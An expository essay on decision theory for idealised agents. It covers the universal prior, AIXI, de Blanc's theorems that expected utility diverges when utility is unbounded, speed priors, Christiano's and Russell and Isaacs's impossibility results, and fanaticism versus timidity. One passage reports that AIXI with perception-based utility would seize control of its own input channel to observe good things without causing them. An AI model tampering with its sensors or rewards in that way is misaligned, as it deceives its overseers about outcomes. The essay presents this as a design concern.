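These agents start from the universal prior, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It is defined using a computer that can run any program, with programs written as strings of bits so that no program is the beginning of another. The prior applies the complexity penalty to every program that describes a possible source of the agent's data, giving a program of l bits a weight of 2^-l.

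The agent learns by dropping each program whose output conflicts with the data and keeping the relative weights of the rest. If a program of l bits generates the data, the agent makes at most about 1.4 × l prediction errors, even over an endless sequence (Leike 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 1,400 errors. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) discusses two well-known difficulties: the prior depends on which computer we choose, and no program can compute it.

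In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined this prior with expected-utility theory to define an idealised agent called AIXI. As Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, each time AIXI acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment and fits its history so far, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. No agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though others may do better in a particular environment.

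Hutter assumes that each reward lies between zero and a fixed maximum and that the agent plans for a finite number of cycles. If the maximum is 1 and the agent plans for 1,000 cycles, its total reward cannot exceed 1,000 in any environment, so neither can its expected total. Leike allows an endless future but keeps every reward between 0 and 1 and multiplies later rewards by discount factors with a finite sum. Another bounded range would work too, since rescaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but without some bound the discounted total can diverge and there may be no best action. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) considers a different condition, under which the rewards at stake shrink towards zero further down the list of environments.

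### De Blanc's two theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers a single choice. The world is a function that takes an action, coded as a whole number, and returns an observation, also coded as a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many actions and is considering a new one. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
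- These probabilities have a computable floor. Given the code of any such function, a program can calculate a positive number that is no greater than the function's probability.
- Utility depends on the observation, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

The universal prior satisfies the second condition even though no program can compute its exact probabilities. If a program of length l bits computes a function, the prior gives that function a probability of at least 2^-l, so we can calculate a lower bound from the program's length.

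Under these assumptions, the sum of probability times utility does not converge for any untried action. A computable utility function gives convergent sums only if it is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to an agent that, like AIXI, repeatedly acts and perceives. The agent's utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions. Utility is computably unbounded from above if a program can compute lower bounds on it from some finite sequences of perceptions, and these bounds can be arbitrarily high. Every policy then has infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility is computably unbounded from below, the expectation is minus infinity or undefined, and if it is computably unbounded in both directions, the expectation is always undefined.

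### Why the sum diverges

The universal prior allows a simple version of the argument. Suppose utility equals the number on a display. For each whole number m, some program displays m². It consists of a fixed part and a specification of m, which takes about log₂ m bits plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The program's probability is therefore at least a constant divided by m × (log₂ m)². Multiplying by the utility, m², gives at least the constant times m/(log₂ m)², which grows without limit. Even if the constant is 2^-1000, this product exceeds 1 for all sufficiently large m.

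De Blanc's proof still applies when the prior falls much faster as programs get longer, provided the prior has a computable lower bound. If all programs are numbered, B(n) can be defined as the largest output of any halting program numbered up to n. B resembles the busy-beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

No computable function F is greater than B at every input. If one were, we could write a program that finds its own number p and outputs F(p). (A standard theorem of computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own number.) B(p) is the largest output among programs numbered up to p, so it would be at least F(p), a contradiction. B therefore exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because if it exceeded one only finitely often, we could add a large enough constant to that function to get a computable function that is always greater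 than B.

Next, for each program n, we construct a world that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. The world then runs program n and searches for an observation whose utility is at least the program's output. The search succeeds because utility is computably unbounded. The agent gives this world a positive probability, and we can calculate a lower bound on that probability from n.

Let F(n) be the largest value of 1/floor, rounded up, among the worlds built from programs up to n. F is computable, so B(n) is at least F(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, take the world built from the program whose output is B(n). That world has a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/F(n), so it contributes at least 1 to the sum. Because B(n) grows without limit, infinitely many different worlds contribute at least 1 each, and the sum cannot converge.

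### Why experience does not help

A long, uneventful history does not make an agent safe, because the worlds in the proof all share that history. Suppose an agent has watched the sun rise on 10,000 mornings. It still gives some probability to a world where the sun rises on exactly those mornings and an enormous number appears in the sky on the next. Each past sunrise was certain in that world, so by Bayes' rule that world's probability is now at least as high as it was at the start. Writing a billion bits of history into a program may multiply its prior by 2^-1,000,000,000, but this factor is the same for every payoff that could follow, so the sum remains infinite.

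The worlds in de Blanc's proof also ignore the agent's actions, so they contribute equally to every policy. Cancelling them still doesn't let us compare turning left with turning right, because some computable worlds pay only if the agent next turns left and others pay only if it turns right. The same construction works for both groups. If we subtract the value of turning right from the value of turning left, infinitely many terms are at least 1 and infinitely many are at most −1, so the difference has no definite value.

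### Giving some worlds zero probability

The LessWrong post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* describes an agent whose utility is unbounded but whose expected utility is finite. World i has probability 3/4^i and returns at most 2^i, whatever the agent does. Utility equals the number returned, so world i contributes at most 3/2^i to the expected utility, which is therefore at most 3.

The arithmetic is right, but the list leaves out almost every computable function. A commenter described a function that matches world 4 for every action the agent has tried and differs for every other action. This function fits the agent's data as well as world 4 does, so de Blanc's first assumption requires giving it a positive probability too. The poster conceded the point.

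The example therefore illustrates a way around the theorem without refuting it. Another comment suggests giving zero probability to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses.

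The agent would also have to exclude many worlds. If it ignores every program longer than a million bits, it has finitely many worlds to consider, and its expected utility is finite as long as each world's utility is finite. But a short program can compute 3↑↑↑3, and every program within the limit has a prior of at least about 10^-301,030, so the agent is still open to Pascal's mugging. If it instead excludes every world with more than some number of lives, it can never discover that it lives in such a world.

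### Penalising running time

A program that simulates 3↑↑↑3 lives may be short, but it takes a very long time to run. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which penalises running time as well as length. In a simple version, a program of length l that runs for t steps gets a weight of 2^-l/t. If every life takes at least one step to simulate, a world with U lives needs at least U steps, so dividing by t offsets the payoff, as the leverage penalty does, and the expectation is finite.

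This prior has no computable positive lower bound. If it had one, we could calculate a limit on how long a program might run before halting, and so decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. The leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty avoids the theorem for a similar reason, since we generally cannot know how much is at stake in a program's world without running the program.

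One commenter on the LessWrong post objects that de Blanc's condition is odd because it requires a minimum probability for each program before anyone knows whether the program describes a world. This is a fair objection to applying the theorem to every open-minded agent, but the theorem still applies to an agent that uses the universal prior, because that prior meets the condition.

Penalising running time works only if producing more utility takes more computation. A program can write a 1 followed by m zeros in roughly m steps. If utility equals the number on a display, the payoff is 10^m, but the penalty multiplies the program's probability by only about 1/m. The expected-utility sum then diverges again.

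The penalty also affects what the agent can learn. Leike's guarantees for a later version of the speed prior cover only environments whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that even an environment with a short description can take extensive computation to predict. Leike's bound on the agent's extra prediction errors also grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, whereas the universal prior's bound for a computable sequence is fixed.

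An agent with a speed prior also tends to doubt whatever takes a lot of computation to simulate. Suppose a program that simulates the universe runs a trillion times faster if it leaves out the galaxies the agent will never see. The speedup raises the program's probability about as much as shortening it by 40 bits would, so if the instruction to leave the galaxies out takes fewer than 40 bits, the agent will think they probably don't exist. If the agent cares about people who might live there, using a speed prior to make the expected-utility sum finite risks a serious mistake.

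### Utility defined on the world

De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to caring about your perception of your family and friends instead of about them. The assumption also gives an agent a reason to tamper with its own sensors. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, warns that AIXI would take control of its input channel if it could, to observe good things without bringing them about. Mennen instead defines utility on the world.

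An argument similar to de Blanc's theorem applies to these agents, although the theorem itself does not. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a program that replays the agent's entire history, stored as fixed data, and then simulates one long, happy life m↑↑↑m times. Specifying the program takes a constant number of bits plus about log₂ m bits for m, so its prior probability is roughly a constant divided by m. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, the term for m in the expected-utility sum is roughly proportional to (m↑↑↑m)/m, and the sum diverges.

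The same program could make paperclips instead of lives. Defining utility on the world gives the agent a better goal, but expected utility is finite only if the new utility function is bounded or has some other special feature.

### Bounded and uncomputable utility

De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. Bounding utility makes every expected utility finite under any prior, but it also makes the agent nearly indifferent between outcomes whose utilities are close to the bound.

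He also mentions an unbounded utility function that no program can compute, equal to the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions. He states that every policy has a finite expected utility under this function. This is true for the example prior in his 2009 paper, which gives program number i a weight of 2^-i, because the utility grows no faster than the logarithm of i. It is not true for the universal prior. About 2^m numbers have m binary digits, and each has a prior of at least roughly 1/(2^m × m²). Most of them have a utility of about m, so together they contribute at least roughly 1/m to the expected utility. The total over all m is infinite because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

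A utility function that grew even more slowly could have a finite expectation. But an agent with such a goal would want complicated perceptions, and few designers would want to build one. Lives and paperclips are easy to count, so this exception does not cover utility functions that count them.

### General utility functions for AIXI

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function on whole histories of actions and perceptions. Wyeth and Hutter first had to deal with the fact that the agent's probabilities for the next perception can add up to less than 1. This happens because some programs in the universal mixture produce a few perceptions and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so they stay in the mixture.

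Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The utility function must then assign a number to finite histories as well as infinite ones, and the value of a policy is its ordinary expected utility over both. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The agent then considers every probability distribution that makes each event at least as likely as the mixture does, and values a policy by the lowest expected utility among them. In effect, it assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. For a utility that is never negative, they calculate this value with the Choquet integral, which integrates over b ≥ 0 the probability the mixture gives to a utility of at least b.

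In one of their examples, the interpretation changes which action the agent prefers. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in cycle t are multiplied by 1/2^t. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk receives its reward in cycle t with probability 1/2^t, so if nothing follows death, the policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The ignorance interpretation instead assumes the worst possible continuation, which still gives 1 in every cycle because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

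If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the Choquet integral gives the same value as AIXI's usual formula. Wyeth says in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the paper, that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. The paper also acknowledges that ignorance alone does not give an agent a reason to assume the worst.

De Blanc's theorem also applies to an agent that assumes the worst. The mixture assigns probability to the worlds in his proof, and the agent's pessimism affects only the probability that the mixture leaves unassigned. If utility is never negative and is computably unbounded, the Choquet integral is infinite for every policy.

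Wyeth and Hutter avoid this by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of any endless history determines its utility as closely as we like. Continuity implies a bound on utility, though they don't list one as a separate assumption. Every endless history has a finite beginning that determines its utility to within 1. Because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions in each cycle, we can choose finitely many of these beginnings so that every endless history, and all but finitely many of the histories that stop, starts with one of them. The utility of every history therefore lies below some fixed number.

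Continuity also rules out some bounded utilities. In another of their examples, the agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle t is worth 1 − 1/t. Utility never exceeds 1, but waiting one more cycle is always better, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

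## Principles that unbounded utility violates when outcomes are infinitely many

Preferences that grow without limit conflict with several plausible principles of rational choice once a prospect can have infinitely many outcomes. These principles don't involve sums or utility numbers, so an agent with such preferences can't avoid the conflict by replacing the expected-utility formula with another way of ranking prospects whose expectations are infinite or undefined.

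### Christiano's impossibility results

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published several theorems of this kind. He starts from an agent's preferences between prospects and does not assume that the agent can compare every pair. Let A < B mean that the agent prefers B to A, and let ½A + ½B stand for a fair coin toss between A and B. His simplest theorem shows that no preferences meet all three of these conditions:

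- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers B to A while also preferring A to B. In symbols, A < B and B < A are never both true.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome z and an endless list of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before, measured from z. In symbols, z < ½z + ½x₁, and xₖ < ½z + ½xₖ₊₁ for every k.
- Dominance: improving every part of a mixture improves the mixture. In symbols, if Aᵢ < Bᵢ for every i, and the probabilities pᵢ add up to 1, then p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … < p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + ….

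An agent that counts lives without limit meets the second condition. Let z be saving nobody, and let the other outcomes be saving 1, 3, 9, 27 lives, and so on. An even chance of saving 3 lives or nobody is worth 1.5 lives to this agent, so it prefers that chance to saving 1 life for certain.

The proof considers the prospect

X = ½z + ¼x₁ + ⅛x₂ + (1/16)x₃ + …

and improves each part of it:

1. Replace z with the coin toss ½z + ½x₁, which the agent prefers to z.
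2. Replace x₁ with ½z + ½x₂, which the agent prefers to x₁.
3. Go on in the same way, replacing every xₖ with ½z + ½xₖ₊₁.
4. Call the new prospect Y. Every part has improved, so X < Y by Dominance.
5. Work out the probabilities in Y. Every coin toss gives z half the time, so z has a total probability of ½. The outcome x₁ can come only from the first replacement, with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. The outcome x₂ can come only from the second, with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and so on.
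6. These are the probabilities in X, so Y and X are the same prospect. The agent therefore prefers X to itself, which Antisymmetry forbids.

An agent can escape by treating all infinitely good prospects as equally good, so that the replacements bring no improvement, but it then violates Dominance. Christiano's second set of theorems shows more exactly what is wrong with this escape. Let A ≤ B mean that B is at least as good as A. He weakens Dominance to require only that if Aᵢ ≤ Bᵢ for every i, the mixture of the Bs is at least as good as the mixture of the As. He then adds transitivity and a condition called intermediate mixtures, which requires that if A < B, any gamble between them is better than A and worse than B (A < pA + (1 − p)B < B for every p between 0 and 1).

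These conditions also conflict with unbounded utilities. Let the probabilities in X fall more slowly, with 1/3 for z, 2/9 for x₁, 4/27 for x₂ and so on, each two thirds of the one before. First replace x₁ with z. Then pair each remaining prize xₖ₊₁ with an equal chance of z, and replace the resulting coin toss with a certain xₖ. The new prospect, Y, gives z with probability 1/9, x₁ with probability 8/27, x₂ with probability 16/81 and so on. Neither change improves the prospect, so Y ≤ X. But a ¼ chance of z and a ¾ chance of Y give exactly the probabilities in X. Since Y is better than z, the condition on intermediate mixtures requires X < Y, which contradicts Y ≤ X. An agent that ranks all infinitely good prospects equally also violates this condition, because it considers a one-in-a-million chance of playing the St Petersburg game as good as playing it for certain.

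#### Gains and losses together

The conflict is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Christiano then needs only a very mild form of Dominance: a mixture is better than an outcome z if every part of it is better than z, and worse if every part is worse.

Suppose a prospect yields utilities of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, and let z have utility 0. If we pair +1 with −3, +9 with −27, and so on, the gain in each pair is twice as likely as the loss but only a third as large, so the pairs are worth −1/3, −3, −27 and so on. Every pair is worse than z, so the whole prospect is worse than z. If we instead leave +1 on its own and pair −3 with +9, −27 with +81, and so on, the pairs are worth +1, +9, +81 and so on. The +1 and every pair are now better than z, so the same prospect is also better than z.

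If each outcome is exactly twice the size of the last, with alternating signs (+1, −2, +4, −8 and so on), every pair in the first arrangement is worth 0. The second arrangement also consists of pairs worth 0, plus a ½ chance of +1. An agent therefore can't even hold that a mixture of prospects exactly as good as z is itself exactly as good as z, unless it denies that adding a chance of something better improves a mixture.

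Each way out gives up something different:

| Escape | Condition given up | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bound utility | Unbounded utilities | The list of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, must end |
| Call infinitely good prospects incomparable | Dominance | The agent may see no reason to accept an extra dollar in every possible case |
| Call infinitely good prospects equal | Dominance and intermediate mixtures | A tiny chance of the St Petersburg game is as good as the game |
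| Ignore very small probabilities | Dominance, even for mixtures of two prospects | Mixing can push an outcome below the threshold and reverse a preference |
| Let only gains, or only losses, grow without limit | Unbounded utilities in both directions | This removes the conflict over signed payoffs, but not the earlier ones |
| Consider only some prospects | The assumption that preferences cover every probability distribution | The agent has no guidance if its own beliefs fall outside the permitted set |

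Switching to more exotic numbers, such as the hyperreals, which include infinite quantities, does not help, because the proofs compare prospects without assigning numbers to them. Christiano considers bounding utility the easiest escape. For those who refuse to bound it, he suggests no longer representing uncertainty with probability distributions, though he does not say what should replace them. He first turned against unbounded utility because, when he counted people without limit, he could not get coherent answers to practical questions such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress.

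### Why no outcome is worth exactly one game

Russell and Isaacs (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Infinite Prospects* by asking what the St Petersburg game is worth. Their character Lin values every dollar equally and ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected money. She also prefers one prospect to another if it is sure to be at least as good and might be better.

A version of the game that stops after n tosses is worth n dollars to Lin. The full game never pays less than this version and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars for every n. But it cannot be worth as much as something infinitely valuable, such as true love, because it always pays a finite sum. Anyone who gave up something worth more than every finite sum to play would be certain to end up worse off. Anything Lin could give up to play is therefore worth either less or more than the game.

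No new outcome could be exactly as good as the St Petersburg game. It would be either no better than some finite sum, and so worse than the game, or better than every finite sum, and so better than the game. By contrast, a bet that pays one dollar if a die shows six is worth a sixth of a dollar, and a mint could make a coin of that value, though none does. The St Petersburg game therefore rules out every theory that gives each prospect a utility of the same kind as its outcomes have, whether the utilities are real numbers, hyperreals or anything else.

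### The Countable Sure-Thing Principle

The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle, one of the central principles of decision theory, with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now. Russell and Isaacs extend the principle from a finite list of possibilities to a countably infinite one, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

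The Countable Sure-Thing Principle applies to any two options A and B and any division of the possibilities into countably many events, each with positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each event, B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better than A given at least one of the events, B is better overall.

Lin violates the principle that if you would prefer one option to another whatever you learned, you should prefer it now. Let A and B be two St Petersburg games played with different coins, each paying 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. If Lin learns that A's first heads came on toss 4, A is worth 16 dollars, and she prefers B because its expected payoff is infinite. She would prefer B whatever toss it was, so by the principle she should prefer B to A now. By the same reasoning about learning B's result, she should also prefer A to B now, and she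 cannot do both.

Russell and Isaacs state the same idea for mixtures and call it Countable Independence. If Xᵢ ≤ Yᵢ for every i, then p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + … ≤ p₁Y₁ + p₂Y₂ + …, and the second mixture is strictly better if some Yᵢ with positive probability is strictly better than Xᵢ. For finite mixtures, this is equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Countable Independence rules out the St Petersburg game G, which is better than each of its prizes. G is a mixture of those prizes, and replacing each prize with G gives a mixture that is still just G. By Countable Independence, the second mixture is strictly better than the first, so G would have to be better than itself.

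Countable Independence still allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that complete and transitive preferences satisfy the principle exactly when lists of bounded numbers can represent them. An agent with such preferences compares expected values for the first entry in each list and uses later entries only to break ties. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home. She always prefers the higher chance of the aquarium, however small the difference, and considers the park only when those chances are equal. She satisfies the principle even though the aquarium is infinitely better than the park for her, whereas an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips, with no upper limit, violates it.

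The lists can be infinitely long, but each must have a first entry. An agent can therefore give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever. It cannot give each day absolute priority over the day before, because then no day would come first. Russell and Isaacs say they find this structure surprising and would not defend it by intuition, but they accept it because the argument leads to it.

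### Trading every result for a fresh game

A dealer could use Lin's preferences to take her money. Suppose she holds a ticket for game A, and the dealer offers to tell her the result and then exchange her winnings for a fresh game, B, for a fee of 100 dollars. If A has paid 16 dollars, she gives up the 16 and pays 100 more, because B is worth more than 116 dollars to her. She would also trade if A had paid a million dollars, because every result of A is finite and B is worth more to her than any finite amount.

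So if she listens, she is certain to end up with B minus 100 dollars. Before she heard the result, A and B offered the same chances of the same prizes, so B minus 100 dollars was worse than A, which she could have kept. The dealer can then reveal the result of B and sell her game C. After ten rounds she has paid 1,000 dollars in fees and handed back the winnings from ten games. She holds one unplayed game, which has a 511 in 512 chance of paying less than those fees.

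Suppose Lin foresees this, and the dealer will leave for 50 dollars. She expects to end up with B minus 100 if she listens and A minus 50 if she pays him to leave. She prefers the second, so she pays 50 dollars to avoid free information. I. J. Good's theorem shows that, under ideal conditions, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser never does this, because it can choose at least as well with the information as without it.

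A long but finite game does not have this effect. If A and B stop after 1,000 tosses, each is worth 1,000 dollars. Lin then trades only if A has paid 512 dollars or less and keeps any larger prize. Hearing the result first raises her expectation to about 1,889 dollars, of which 991 comes from the prizes she keeps. In the full game no prize is large enough to keep, so learning the result cannot help her in this way.

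In another of Russell and Isaacs's examples, Lin loses money in every possible case. A stranger in another town offers her a ticket for B and 100 dollars in exchange for her ticket for A. The round trip costs only 50 dollars, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid 16 dollars, and she no longer wants to trade. She would refuse whatever B had paid, so she always goes home with A and 50 dollars less than if she had never left.

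Lin's preferences are inconsistent even though no dealer can supply a St Petersburg game, which makes the trick hard to carry out. By de Blanc's theorems, some agents face prospects of this kind without any dealer.

### Whether exploitation shows irrationality

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent must be safe from such losses. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) defends unbounded utility in this way. Its example is Methuselah, who says that for any probability above zero, there is some number of extra years of life such that he would prefer that chance of getting them to a guaranteed dollar. His preferences seem coherent, but only an unbounded utility function can represent them.

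They examine a set of bets devised by the philosopher Vann McGee. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails:

- Bet 1 wins 3 dollars if tails comes on toss 1.
- Bet 2 loses 4 dollars if tails comes on toss 1 and wins 9 if it comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3 loses 10 dollars if tails comes on toss 2 and wins 21 if it comes on toss 3.
- Bet 4 loses 22 dollars if tails comes on toss 3 and wins 45 if it comes on toss 4.

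The list of bets is infinite. Bet 1 has an expected gain of 1.50 dollars, and every later bet n has an expected gain of 1/2^n dollars. Yet someone who takes all of them loses exactly one dollar, no matter when the first tails comes up, because each win is one dollar less than the loss on the next bet.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the gambler should choose among whole sets of bets. The first n bets together have an expected gain of 2 − 1/2^n dollars, so a million bets are better than a thousand, and no set is best. This doesn't make taking all of them a good idea, because the full set yields −1 dollar even though the expected gain approaches 2 dollars as n grows. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which the utility of the accumulated choices approaches a limit but the utility of making all of them is far below it.

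The same thing can happen when utility is bounded. In a story that Arntzenius and colleagues call Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and God will expel Eve from the Garden if she takes infinitely many of them. Whatever else she takes, she is better off taking one more piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden, even though the prize is limited to one apple. If Eve can bind herself in advance, she can take a million pieces and stop. If she can't, and her present choice has no effect on later ones, taking each piece is still rational. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself, and that her loss is not evidence of irrationality.

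This is a good answer to arguments that need infinitely many choices, but Lin makes only two. When she pays the dealer to leave, and when she makes the wasted trip, another strategy would certainly have left her better off, and no other strategy was certain to beat that one. Russell and Isaacs point out that in her case it is a game that has infinitely many possible results, and that people often learn the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers.

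Arntzenius and colleagues also say that a rational person may lose in games with only two rounds because she cannot bind her future self. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence does not depend on infinity. If it excuses Lin, it also excuses people who violate Savage's original principle in cases with two or three possibilities, and decision theorists commonly count such losses against them. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also examines how the defence affects other debates in decision theory and recommends rejecting it.

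Lin could avoid losing money by binding herself to keep A. But her present preferences would still conflict with those she would have after any result, and Christiano's proofs don't involve a sequence of choices. At most, a defender of unbounded utility can claim that principles such as Dominance hold only for finite mixtures. Russell and Isaacs take that possibility seriously. They say that Methuselah's preferences seem fine to them and that they find similar arguments about saving large numbers of people even more persuasive, but that they are not sure what to think.

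### Restricting the prospects

All of these conflicts depend on prospects such as the St Petersburg game, so an agent might keep unbounded utility by refusing to rank such prospects. The strictest form of this restriction allows only prospects with finitely many outcomes, the case that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers. Christiano objects that it is hard to maintain. Even if each decision a person makes has finitely many possible outcomes, she might face any of infinitely many decisions. Her parents' choices about how to raise her affect what she would do in all of them, so those choices have infinitely many possible outcomes.

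A looser rule admits any prospect whose expected utility is finite when gains and losses are counted separately, such as a game that pays k dollars if the first heads comes on toss k, which is worth 2 dollars. The Countable Sure-Thing Principle holds for these prospects because a prospect's overall expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each event, weighted by the events' probabilities. Their expected utilities also remain finite after the agent learns something that had a positive probability. For example, if utility is never negative and a prospect has an expected utility of 6, learning something that had a probability of 1/100 can raise its expected utility to at most 600.

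But an infinite mixture of prospects in this set can fall outside it. A certain prize of 2^k dollars is an admissible prospect for each k. If the agent doesn't know which of these prizes it will get, and assigns the k-th a probability of 1/2^k, it faces the St Petersburg game. The rule therefore restricts what the agent may believe as well as which prospects it may rank.

#### Savage's axioms without completeness

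Savage's 1954 theory shows why it matters which prospects a theory covers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. He and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered that his axioms imply that utility is bounded, which he had not intended.

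Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) traces this result to completeness, Savage's requirement that the agent rank every act. If utility were unbounded, some acts would have infinite or undefined expected utility, and Wakker knows of no sensible complete ranking of those acts. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* had already relaxed completeness.

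Wakker starts with acts that have finitely many consequences and admits others if they meet two conditions. First, the act must be exactly as good as some act with finitely many consequences. Second, if the agent prefers the act to one with finitely many consequences, it must still prefer the act when the best consequences are capped at some high enough level, with a matching condition for the worst ones. The game that pays k dollars meets both conditions. For example, an agent that prefers it to a guaranteed 1.99 dollars still does when the prize is capped at 10 dollars, because the capped game is worth about 1.998 dollars. The St Petersburg game fails the first condition because no act with finitely many consequences is exactly as good, for much the same reason that Lin could find no fair price.

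The theorem keeps the substance of Savage's other axioms and allows familiar unbounded distributions, such as the normal distribution, but it leaves the excluded acts unranked. Wakker does not consider this a serious loss, because he regards completeness as the most questionable assumption in decision theory.

#### Adding some infinite games by limits

Richard Kennaway's *Utility need not be bounded* keeps more prospects than Wakker does. Kennaway compares the problem to defining the area under a curve. Mathematicians start with simple curves, extend the definition by taking limits, and accept that some curves have no defined area. He likewise starts with acts that have finitely many consequences and adds limits of them. The St Petersburg game then has infinite utility, while the utility of the Pasadena game, whose sum depends on the order of its terms, is undefined.

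Allowing the St Petersburg game brings back some of the earlier problems. Kennaway ranks it equal to the same game with every prize increased by one, although the second game is better for any run of tosses. He also accepts that Savage's sure-thing axiom fails. Suppose two options both give the St Petersburg game if a coin lands tails, but one gives 1 dollar for heads and the other gives 2. They differ only if the coin lands heads, and 2 dollars is better than 1, so the axiom favours the second option. Kennaway assigns both options infinite utility, so they tie.

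One reader compared excluding the Pasadena game to claiming a way around Arrow's theorem while leaving out the elections that cause trouble. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can meet a certain list of fair-sounding conditions. The reader added that some people do assign a positive probability to being offered such a game. Kennaway replied that his axioms exclude less than Savage's do, and that he gives the offer no credence because it lies outside the theory.

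That reply works for an agent that shares his beliefs. But for an agent with a universal prior and a computably unbounded utility, every available policy would either have infinite value or fall outside the theory, so the agent would need a different prior before it could use his axioms. Even then, none of these restrictions protects it from Pascal's mugging. The standard offer, a 10^-10 chance of 10^15 units for a price of 5, has two possible outcomes and a finite expectation, so every version of the theory covers it and implies that the agent should pay.

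## The choice between fanaticism and timidity

Tiny probabilities cause trouble even when every prospect has finitely many outcomes, and even for agents that do not maximise expected utility. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning it by a tenth of one percent.

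| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1 in 2 |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

After n trades, the ticket has at most two possible outcomes and a finite expected value of 9.99^n years. Each trade looks good, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die at once. She could have stopped after ten trades with a 99% chance of ten billion years of life.

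### The three-way choice

Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking prospects has at least one of three features:

- Fanaticism: for every sure good and every probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that this probability of winning it is better than the sure good. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- Timidity: for every percentage, however small, there is a prize and a chance of winning it such that no finite prize would make up for lowering that chance by that percentage.
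- Intransitivity: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof generalises the devil's trades:

1. Suppose an agent is not timid. Then there is some percentage, say a tenth of one percent, by which she will always lower her chance of success if the new prize is large enough.
2. Start her with any sure good and offer her such trades repeatedly. After n trades her chance of success is 0.999^n, which eventually falls below any probability p we care to name.
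3. Each ticket is better than the one before. If her preferences are transitive, the last ticket is better than the sure good.
4. Raising the last ticket's chance of success to exactly p can only improve it. So a chance p of some finite prize is better than the sure good, and she is a fanatic.

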